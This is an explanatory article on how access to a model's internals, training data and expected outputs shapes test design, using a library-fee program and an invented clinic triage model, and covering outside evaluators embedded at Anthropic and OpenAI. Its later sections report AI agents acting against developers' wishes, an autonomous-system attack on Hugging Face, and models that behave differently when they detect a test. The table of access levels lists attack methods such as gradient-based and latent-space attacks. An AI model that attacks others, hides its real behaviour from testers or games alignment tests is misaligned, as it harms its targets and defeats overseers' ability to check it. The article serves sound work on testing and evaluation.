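# How knowledge of a model's internals, training data and expected outputs shapes the design of tests for AI systems

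## Test cases, coverage, and what it means to see inside an AI system

Testing an AI system means running it on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. How testers choose the inputs and decide which outputs are right depends on what they know about the algorithm, its training data, and the outputs it should give. Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from ordinary software engineering, where people write every rule the program follows. The terms are easiest to learn on such programs, and some need adjusting for trained models.

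### A program with readable rules

Suppose a library charges for late books. Its specification, the written statement of what the program must do, has four requirements:

1. A book that comes back on time costs nothing.
2. A late book costs 20 cents for each day it is late.
3. No fee exceeds 10 euros.
4. Borrowers under 12 pay nothing.

A programmer turns this into a few lines of code:

```
fee = 0
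if days_late > 0:
    fee = 0.20 * days_late
if fee > 10:
    fee = 10
return fee
```

The program here is the *system under test*, the whole of what the tester is examining. The tester examines it by writing test cases. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), an international standard for software testing, defines a test case as a "set of preconditions, inputs and expected results". One test case for the library would be an adult borrower, a book 60 days late and an expected fee of 10 euros. Many AI systems write free text, which has no single expected result, so it is more useful to define a *test case* slightly more loosely, as an input, the conditions under which the tester gives it, and a rule for judging the output.

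A *test oracle* is whatever a tester uses to decide whether an output is right. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report on AI in the same series, gives the specification as the usual oracle and lists a similar program or a human expert as alternatives. For the library, the specification and some arithmetic are enough. Sixty days at 20 cents comes to 12 euros, and the third requirement reduces that to 10.

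*Coverage* is the share of items on a list that the tests have exercised. The items can be requirements, kinds of input, or parts of the code. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, describes two common measures for code. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of branches they take, and every "if" has two branches, one for true and one for false. The 60-day test executes every line of the library program, so it alone reaches 100% statement coverage. But it takes only the true branch of each "if", two of the four conditional branches. A second test, with a book returned on time and an expected fee of zero, takes both false branches and brings branch coverage to 100%.

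Both tests pass, but the program is still wrong because no line in it deals with the borrower's age. ISTQB calls this a defect of omission and warns that tests built from the code may miss it, since the missing rule has no code. The two tests would also miss a wrong rate. If the programmer had typed 0.30 instead of 0.20, the 60-day fee would be 18 euros before the cap and 10 after it, as expected. The two tests exercise only the first and third requirements, so requirements coverage is 50%. A test of a child who is ten days late, and should pay nothing, would expose the missing age rule. A test of an adult who is ten days late, and should pay 2 euros, would expose the wrong rate. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which items were counted. Even covering every item on a good list cannot prove that no faults remain.

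### What changes when the rules come from data

The example used from here on is invented. A language model, which is a neural network that has learned to predict text, marks patients' messages to a clinic as urgent or routine. Its developers trained it on 40,000 past messages from three clinics, each with the mark it had received at the time. Of these, 2,000 (5%) were urgent and 38,000 were routine. The system under test includes the model, the instructions sent to it with each message, any filters, any tools the model can use, and the software that reads the answer and puts the message in a queue. If the model correctly answers "Urgent." but the software recognises only the word without the full stop, the patient has to wait.

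Nobody wrote a rule about chest pain for this system. In *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) describe programming as deductive, because programmers work from rules to code, and training as inductive, because it derives the logic from examples. A fault can therefore be in the data. If staff at one clinic had habitually marked reactions to new medicines as routine, the model would probably learn to do the same, even if the code contained no mistakes.

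The inner workings of a neural network are numbers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's *activation*. For example, if a neuron has inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −3, the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the function only replaces negative numbers with zero, the activation is also 0.5. Raising the first input by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.02. That rate of change, here 2, is a *gradient*, and software can compute gradients for every input and weight in a network.

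Training uses gradients to adjust the weights step by step to improve a numerical *objective*. A common choice for a system like the clinic's is to penalise the model by −ln *p* for each message, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the recorded mark. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Unless the developers increase the penalty for urgent messages, this objective treats a missed emergency and a false alarm as equally bad, which the clinic surely doesn't.

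Reading all of a network's weights will not reveal a rule about chest pain. Such networks can have billions of parameters, as *DeepKnowledge* (2024) points out, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Code coverage doesn't help much either, because the program that runs the network performs much the same multiplications for every message, so one message may execute nearly all of the code. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a newer specification for testing AI systems, accordingly separates tests of the code, the model and the data. Researchers have also proposed neuron coverage, which counts neurons instead of lines of code, but its value is disputed.

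The specification is usually weaker too. The library's four requirements determine the fee for every borrower, but a clinic might write only that messages needing attention the same day are urgent. That leaves open whether a message from a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets is urgent. Deciding what the output should have been is itself difficult, and Barr, Harman and colleagues discuss this as the "test oracle problem".

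The library program returns the same fee for the same book every time, but a language model's output can vary between runs. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it often draws at random from those probabilities. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9 for a certain message about chest pain. A single run passes nine times in ten, and three runs in a row all pass about 73% of the time (0.9³), although a tenth of all runs would send the message to the wrong queue. The judging rule in a test case therefore has to specify how many runs to make and how many must pass. Marijan and Gotlieb treat this variation as intrinsic to machine learning, which overstates the case a little. If the weights stay fixed and the software always takes the most probable answer, the clinic system will give nearly the same marks on every run, though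 it may still change when the developers retrain it.

Developers normally use part of their data, the *training data*, to set the weights and hold back another part, the *test data*, to assess the finished model. ISO/IEC's 2025 specification treats the two as disjoint. The separation matters because a model can do well on examples from its training without being able to handle new ones. The label attached to each example is often called "ground truth", but according to the same specification it need not match reality, and in the clinic's data it records only what somebody decided on the day.

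The word "testing" has two meanings, which Marijan and Gotlieb trace to two research communities. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean measuring a model's accuracy on held-back data. Software testers mean checking a whole system against a range of qualities, including how its parts work together. The wider meaning is more useful for the clinic, because a model that marked every message as routine would be right 95% of the time on data like the three clinics' but would miss every urgent patient.

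### Four kinds of access

How much of all this a tester can see varies a great deal. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access, here with the clinic as illustration:

| Access | What the tester can use | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the tester's choice and the outputs they produce | Send a message and see which mark it gets |
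| Grey-box | Some inner information as well, such as output probabilities or certain activations | See that the model gave "urgent" a probability of 0.52 |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the freedom to train the model further | Compute which words in a message moved that probability |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how people built and use the system: training data, source code, documentation, earlier test results | Read the 40,000 messages and their marks |

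Black-, grey- and white-box access form a scale of increasing access to the model, and grey-box access covers a wide range. Near the white-box end is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets a tester run any procedure on the model through an interface but not copy its weights. Outside-the-box access is separate from this scale, because a tester may have all of a model's weights and know nothing about its training data, or may read all the training data without being able to query the model.

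A tester with only black-box access finds it hard to tell the parts of a system apart. If a message about a severe allergic reaction turns up in the routine queue, the tester cannot see whether the model marked it wrongly or a filter removed the important sentence first. Yet outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

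Definitions of black-, grey- and white-box access vary. Charnock and colleagues use the terms only for levels of access to the model, and treat information about the model and the time allowed for testing separately. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after something has gone wrong, counts the training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access. Source code can also cause confusion. Looking inside the library program means reading its code, but a trained model's rules are in its weights, and Casper and colleagues class source code as outside-the-box access. It is therefore worth asking whether an evaluator said to have had "white-box access" also saw the training data.

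### What the tester sees and where the tests come from

In the software-testing literature, "black-box" and "white-box" have an older meaning, which is about where tests come from. ISTQB defines black-box testing as deriving tests from the specification and white-box testing as deriving them from the internal structure. ISO/IEC/IEEE makes much the same distinction. Casper and colleagues instead use the terms to describe what an auditor has access to. People switch between the two meanings without noticing.

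It helps to keep the colour words for what the tester can see and use, and to name a test by its source. A *requirement-based test* comes from what the system is supposed to do, for example "A message describing crushing chest pain must be marked urgent." An engineer with every weight of the clinic model on her own machine and an outsider who can only send messages can write the same test. ISTQB notes that tests of this kind stay useful when the implementation changes but the required behaviour does not, so the clinic could run it again after retraining the model or buying another one.

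Other tests do need access, though often only while someone is designing them. Using gradients, the engineer might discover that the word "just" pushes the model strongly towards "routine", and write the message "just some tightness in my chest since this morning". She needed white-box access to find that message, but a colleague who has never seen the weights could run it. A tester who can read the training data might notice that hardly any of the messages are in Spanish and write twenty urgent ones in that language. Tests can also come from experience, which ISTQB treats as a separate source. A nurse who remembers patients describing a stroke as "feeling a bit odd" can turn that into a good test case without any access to the model or its training data.

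The library program showed why the source of a test matters. Tests built from its code reached every branch but missed the requirement about children. Tests built from requirements have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure how much of the internal structure they exercise. More access gives testers more sources to draw on, but they may not use them. If a developer's staff, who have white-box access, run 500 requirement-based tests on the clinic system, the results are still evidence only about its outputs. Casper and colleagues conclude that audit results cannot be properly interpreted without knowing both what access the auditors had and what methods they used. Interpreting the 500 tests therefore requires knowing what the staff could see and how they came up with each message.

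## What to find out before writing tests, and how much access to ask for

A tester needs facts about the clinic system to decide which messages to send it and how to judge its answers. Many of these facts are easier to get by asking the people who built and run the system than by sending it messages. What they tell her also shows which kinds of access she needs.

### An inventory of the system

The table lists seven things to find out first. Testers rarely learn all of them, so the last column suggests how to proceed when nobody can or will answer.

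| Item | What it changes in the tests | If it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | Which inputs belong in the tests, and which ones the system should refuse or pass to a person | Write down an assumed use, ask the system's owner to confirm it, and report results for that use only |
| Model type and sources of randomness | How many times to run each test, and how many runs must pass | Send twenty inputs ten times each and count how often the answers change |
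| Components around the model: filters, tools, and retrieval (software that looks up documents and adds them to the input) | Whether to test parts separately, and which faults could arise between them | Test the whole system and don't blame the model for a failure without further evidence |
| Training objective | Which kinds of mistake the training did little to discourage | Assume it treated all mistakes alike, and count each kind separately |
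| Training data, its sources and cutoff date | Which groups, topics and recent events the model has hardly met, and which test items it may have met already | Write new test items, including some about recent events and some from groups the data probably lacks |
| Definition of a right output | The rule for judging each test | Ask several qualified people to judge the same sample separately, and see where they disagree |
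| Earlier test results | Where to look harder, and which old faults to check again | Treat every area as untested and start with the failures that would do most harm |

The suggested randomness check uses twenty inputs because a single input could easily be misleading. If a message's mark changes in one run out of ten, ten runs on that message will still all give the same mark about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

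For the clinic, three of the rows might look like this once the tester has talked to the developers and the staff:

| Item | What the tester learns | Tests that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | Patients of any age may write, in English or Spanish. Requests to renew a prescription should go through a separate form, but some patients send them as messages anyway. | Urgent messages in Spanish; a parent writing about a baby; a renewal request that mentions chest pain in passing |
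| Components around the model | A filter removes quoted text from earlier messages and cuts everything after 2,000 characters. The model has no tools. | Long messages with the worrying symptom at the end; a symptom that appears only in quoted text; the same messages sent to the model without the filter |
| Training data, its sources and cutoff date | The 40,000 messages come from three clinics and stop eighteen months ago. Hardly any are in Spanish. The marks are those that staff gave at the time. | Side effects of medicines introduced since then; messages from a fourth clinic; allergic reactions, with a nurse's fresh judgement in place of the old mark |

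Learning about the 2,000-character limit before writing tests can save a lot of work. Suppose that in one message out of 500, the only urgent symptom comes after the first 2,000 characters. A tester who doesn't know about the filter and draws 500 real messages at random has a 37% chance of drawing no such message. If she does draw one, she may well attribute the failure to the model rather than the filter. If she knew about the limit, she could write ten messages to test it in a few minutes.

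The inventory needs a date because systems change. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing again after significant changes to a system already in use. Its examples include new tools such as web search, further training for a particular field, and longer context windows, which let the model take in more text at once. If the clinic later lets the model look up a patient's medical record, the rows on intended use and components need new answers, and the old test results no longer apply to the system patients are using.

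### From the inventory to a test plan

A filled-in inventory usually yields far more possible tests than anyone has time to run. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), the specification that separates tests of code, model and data, makes risk the main basis for choosing among them. It defines risk as a combination of how probable and how severe a harmful event would be. Testers identify risks, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, combine the two into a level of exposure, and rank the risks before deciding what to do about each one.

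The specification lists six areas to check for risks: development and operating processes, the system's decisions and reasoning, the model, the data, the inputs, and the outputs that feed into other systems. These overlap considerably with the inventory. Estimates of a risk's likelihood can draw on the quality of the requirements, the skills of the staff, the complexity of the system and past experience, so a vague definition of "urgent" is a reason to rate a risk as more likely.

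ISO/IEC doesn't prescribe a formula for exposure here. Many teams score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The clinic might score a missed allergic reaction 3 × 5 = 15, software that misreads the model's answer 2 × 5 = 10, and a false alarm 4 × 2 = 8. The scores are rough, and multiplying them can rank a serious failure too low. A very rare failure that could kill a patient would score 1 × 5 = 5, below the false alarm, and few clinics would accept that order.

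Testers then choose a suitable kind of test for each risk. Software testers usually start with small parts, then test the connections between parts, then the whole system, and finally whether its users accept it. For AI, ISO/IEC adds data quality testing and model testing, typically between the tests of the smallest parts and the tests of the connections. For the allergic reactions, the clinic would have a nurse review the old marks, which is a data quality test and doesn't require running the model. It would then test the model on new messages about allergies. For the misread answer, it would test the connection between the model and the queue. The specification also calls for repeating the initial model tests periodically once the system is in use.

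Reducing one risk can increase another. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are urgent, and the system misses 5 of them and wrongly marks 19 routine messages as urgent. The urgent queue then holds 64 messages. The developers lower the probability threshold for marking a message as urgent. Now the system misses only 2 urgent messages, but it wrongly marks 95 routine ones, and the queue grows to 143. If the nurses can't keep up, some urgent patients will wait longer than before. If the test plan counted only missed urgent messages, the change would look like an improvement.

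To conform to the specification, testers must follow an older ISO series on software testing, numbered 29119, in both their processes and their documentation. They must also determine an appropriate treatment for each risk that testing can address. ISO/IEC only recommends that they identify and record the people with a stake in the tests. It accepts that testing is sometimes the wrong treatment, and that an organisation may do better to accept a risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan. The clinic could, for example, show every patient an emergency number before they write. Testers also don't have to choose between risks and requirements, according to ISO/IEC, since failing to meet the requirements is a major risk in most projects.

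ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, the 2020 technical report on AI cited earlier for its account of test oracles, is part 11 of the older series. The 2025 document starts a separate series on testing AI, with further parts on verification, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and generative text systems. A standards catalogue links the two documents but doesn't mark the newer one as a replacement. The 2025 document is a technical specification, which under ISO's rules can set requirements, whereas a technical report can only inform.

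### What each level of access permits

A test plan may include tests that the tester doesn't have enough access to run. The table, adapted from Casper and colleagues, shows which methods each level of access allows, with short explanations added.

| Method | What the tester does | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Sends prepared inputs and scores the outputs | Black-box |
| Manual attacks | Writes inputs by hand that are meant to cause a failure | Black-box |
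| Transfer-based attacks | Finds inputs that defeat another model, then tries them on this one | Black-box |
| Gradient-free attacks | Has a program alter inputs repeatedly and keep the changes that help | Black-box |
| Probability-guided attacks | Steers the same kind of search by the output probabilities | Grey-box |
| Gradient-based and hybrid attacks | Uses gradients to choose the changes, alone or with other methods | De facto white-box |
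| Latent space attacks | Alters activations inside the network instead of the input | De facto white-box |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Works out which internal parts produce a behaviour | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model a little further to look for dormant abilities | De facto white-box |
| Evaluations of data and methodology | Examines the training data and the developers' choices | Outside-the-box |
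| Complementary evaluations and use of source code | Aims new tests at what earlier tests, documents or code reveal | Outside-the-box |

Even slightly more access can help. Suppose a tester rewords an urgent message in three ways and the clinic system marks all three as urgent. With black-box access, she learns only that none of them caused a failure. If she can also see the probabilities the model assigned to "urgent", say 0.93, 0.91 and 0.55, she knows the third wording is worth pursuing.

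De facto white-box access is enough for every model-based method in the table. According to Casper and colleagues, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights, so a tester doesn't need to ask the developer for a copy. Whether the deeper methods find more faults in practice depends on the method and the model.

Outside-the-box access alone doesn't permit even the simplest test in the table, because a tester can't query documents. It is useful for explaining failures and choosing tests. A tester who reads the clinics' old messages could trace the missed allergic reactions to one clinic's marking habits, so the developers would know what to correct.

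### Black-box access as a minimum

If a tester can get only one kind of access, there is a good argument for asking to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because what it reveals can be definitively attributed to the system. Other evidence is less direct. The training data may show that one clinic marked allergic reactions as routine, but the model may have learned the correct label from the other two clinics. Sending the model messages about allergic reactions shows whether it makes the mistake.

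They also give practical reasons. The developer doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or data, the same audit works on different kinds of model and after retraining, and it costs less than the alternatives. Auditors can also run it before release, on situations that haven't arisen yet. The clinic could use one set of messages to compare systems from two suppliers, even if one used a neural network and the other a list of keywords.

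Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test to decide how much further access it needs. The auditor starts from a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it, so the choice of presumption decides who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the clinic requires that the system miss no more than 5% of urgent messages, and a tester sends it 100 of them. If the presumption is that the system complies, she might call it faulty only at ten misses or more, since a system that misses exactly 5% would do that badly less than 3% of the time. If the presumption is that it doesn't comply, only zero or one miss would be convincing evidence that it does, since a system with a 5% miss rate would do that well about 4% of the time. Four misses would therefore not be enough to call the system faulty under the first presumption or compliant under the second.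 Once the clinic has chosen a presumption, it can largely calculate how many messages the test needs, or whether messages alone can answer the question.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not supply what an injured person needs for a legal claim. In those cases they would add grey-box access or information from other sources. They think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary, because an auditor who has to cover many systems can't tailor the work to each. Casper and colleagues put more weight on what queries miss, and want deeper access wherever the stakes call for closer scrutiny. The two positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur set a minimum level of access and Casper and colleagues describe when to ask for more.

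"Definitively" needs qualifying, though. The evidence applies only to the system that answered the queries, so a tester must have grounds for thinking that users get the same one. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the tests can change the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The most advanced models may also be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently, for instance more safely, during the test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests such models for deceptive behaviour, calls this "evaluation awareness" and sees it as a reason to give outside testers white-box access.

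### Outside testers at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

In 2026 the largest AI developers began to give a few outside organisations access beyond sending queries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early step. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited text a model produces while working towards an answer.

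Until recently, outside testing often meant examining the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo's main example is an attack earlier that year by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Apollo, the behaviour behind the attack arose in development long before final testing could have caught it.

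In September Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

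Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, who use company equipment in Anthropic's offices. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details its terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's. The three arrangements with the clearest terms compare as follows.

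| Tester | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and documents | Its own conclusions. Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that this happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records; approved researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
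| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them purely internal, with raw chains of thought; selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report under its own editorial control, but with no results on internal-only models. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. |

The other two organisations at OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

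None of these arrangements fits neatly on the scale from black-box to white-box, because much of what the companies have shared is outside-the-box material, such as training data, records and conversations with staff. "Employee-like" is also imprecise, since employees differ in what they can see.

The first major test of the Anthropic arrangement came in November. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, had reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, and METR did share its main conclusions freely. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted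 for most of the acceleration, but they could not check much of the reasoning. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet,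 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Based on the published terms, that conclusion seems right.

Testers' right to describe the limits on their work may prove more useful than any single permission. With that information, readers can at least tell whether testers looked and found nothing or were not allowed to look. Transluce will publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will record its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right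 to explain its limitations publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

### Why access alone is not evidence

Better access would not have resolved every doubt about the METR assessment. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain about what it meant. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. EconoTimes reports Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as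 saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The same difficulty arises in the clinic. Suppose a tester with access to every weight and gradient discovers that adding "just" to a message lowers the probability of "urgent" by 0.04 on average. Whether this counts against the system depends on having a stated claim to test. If the claim is that mild wording never moves an urgent message to the routine queue, she can look for urgent messages that move there when "just" is added, and another tester can repeat the check. Without such a claim, the supplier and a critic can disagree about whether the figure is negligible or alarming, and more access won't settle the argument.

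This weakens the case for access as a goal in itself, but it doesn't justify refusing it, because someone who has never seen how a system was trained or monitored will struggle even to formulate the right claims.

### Why developers set limits

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It justified the November redactions on commercial grounds and also argued that the information could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because the details that would help a competitor may be the same ones a reader needs to check the conclusion.

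The security concern has some basis, because attackers target testers too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credits, and that in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. The stolen key worked only for public models, and METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. It called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Its confidentiality policy has six levels (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename.

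Privacy is another problem. Cen and Alur note that regulators in the European Union may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and a clinic's messages are highly personal. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test sets private, since a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions.

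Some arguments for limiting access are weaker. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly true of a neural network's code, but that isn't a reason to deny access to the weights or the training data.

Many of the conflicts have practical solutions. Casper and colleagues suggest de facto white-box access, secure rooms for sensitive material, and legal agreements like those that auditors sign in other industries. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise propose building security into remote evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing, to protect both the evaluators and the developer's model.

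For the clinic system, the tester could reasonably start by asking to query the exact version that patients use, filters included, and to send messages to the model alone. She would also ask for output probabilities, earlier test results, and notice of any change to the system while she is working. She could read the training messages on the clinic's premises, with patients' names removed. She has no use for a copy of the weights, and would request gradients only if she needed them to test for a serious risk in her plan. She would keep her own test messages private until she had run them.

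## Designing tests from the requirements, without looking inside

A tester can build a useful test set for the clinic's system using only its requirements and a way to send it messages. She turns the requirements into statements she can check, sorts the possible messages into groups, and picks tests from inside the groups, from their edges and from combinations of conditions. If she also tests messages drawn at random and the system handles them all correctly, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it could still be failing.

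### Statements that a test can check

The clinic's rule that messages needing attention the same day are urgent is too vague to test. After an hour with the nurses, the tester might have four more precise statements:

1. The system marks a message urgent if it describes anything on the nurses' list of emergency signs, whatever else it contains.
2. The system marks a message urgent if it reports a temperature of 38 °C or more in a baby under three months old.
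3. The system marks a request to renew a prescription routine if the message mentions no new symptom.
4. The model answers with the single word "urgent" or "routine".

Language models can help design tests from requirements. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a developer's instructions for a model and extracts a description of valid inputs and a list of rules for the output. It then writes tests for each rule and for its opposite. For example, it turns the rule that an answer must be only a grammatical tag into a rule that the answer must add the tag's full name, then looks for inputs likely to produce such an answer. On 22 sets of instructions and four models, these tests provoked more rule-breaking answers than tests that a model wrote without first extracting rules, and the tests based on opposites were the most effective.

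The tool's judge receives the instructions and the answer but not the input. It could catch a model that breaks statement 4 by adding an explanation, but it would accept "routine" for a message about a heart attack. Statements 1 to 3 need a judge that also receives the message. *SpecEval* (2025) applies a similar method to the documents AI developers publish about how their models should behave. One model writes test prompts for each statement, and another judges whether each response follows that statement.

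Writing precise statements also exposes gaps. Statement 3 classes a patient who has run out of blood pressure tablets as routine, although a nurse might well want to ring that patient the same day. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives its judge a third verdict, "ambiguous", for cases that the specification doesn't settle. The clinic's tester could use the same verdict and take those cases back to the nurses instead of counting them as passes or failures.

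She should also record which statement each test comes from, so that if the clinic changes the temperature in statement 2, she can find the tests that need new expected results. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) calls this traceability and notes that it is harder when the requirements are informal instructions to a model, because a test and its requirement may share no words.

### Classes and boundaries

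An *equivalence class* is a set of inputs that the tester expects the system to treat the same way, so one of them can represent the rest. The library's lateness rules give three classes: books returned on time, books 1 to 50 days late, and books more than 50 days late, for which the fee stays at 10 euros. A test at 10 days late can replace one at 30 because the same line of code computes both fees.

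*Boundary values* are inputs at the edges of the classes, where programmers often make mistakes. Suppose the programmer adds the missing age rule but exempts borrowers "12 or under" instead of "under 12". Tests with a 7-year-old and a 40-year-old pass, and only a test with a 12-year-old reveals the error.

Statement 2 has two boundaries, so the tester would try temperatures of 37.9 and 38.0 °C, and babies one day short of three months and exactly three months old. Parents seldom state ages and temperatures in such a standard form, so she would add a baby who "turns three months on Friday" and a temperature of 100.4, which is 38 °C in Fahrenheit. The filter that cuts messages after 2,000 characters creates another boundary, so she would write one message in which the symptom ends at character 2,000 and another in which it starts at character 2,001.

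Some boundaries appear only partway through a conversation, such as the point where an appointment system should ask the patient to confirm a cancellation. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester that finds such points through the chat window alone. It holds exploratory conversations, labels each reply by what the agent is doing, and joins the labels into a map of the workflow. Then it leads a new conversation to a point on the map and tries something improper there, such as answering "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. Across four agents, its tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct boundaries per agent, with false-alarm rates of 3% to 7%. When the researchers gave the test writer only a summary of the map instead of specific points to aim at, the tests covered 2 to 7 fewer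 boundaries per agent.

### Why classes are weaker for a trained model

The library's code guarantees that the program treats 10 days and 30 days alike, but nothing guarantees that the model treats all messages in a class alike when patients write to the clinic. The model learned from particular wordings, so it may handle only one of two descriptions of the same allergic reaction correctly, even if the tester thinks they are interchangeable.

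*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on decisions much like the clinic's. The researchers rewrote medical cases to change the patient's gender or tone while trying to preserve the clinical content. They then asked doctors and five language models whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the doctors on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), but its score fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient's language became more colourful.

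A rewrite can change the clinical content as well as the style, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same. On those cases the doctors' accuracy changed by 0.8 points. GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average, and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3, though it had started as the least accurate model. These are older models, and newer ones may show drops of a different size. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove two versions are clinically equivalent, but a sensible tester would still have put such messages in one class.

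Even the alphabet used in a message can change a model's decision. *Script Gap* (2025) compares messages in Indian languages written in their native scripts and in Roman letters. In one example, a patient has a fever and stomach pain three days after colon surgery. The model understood both versions equally well, but the change of script led it to a different triage decision.

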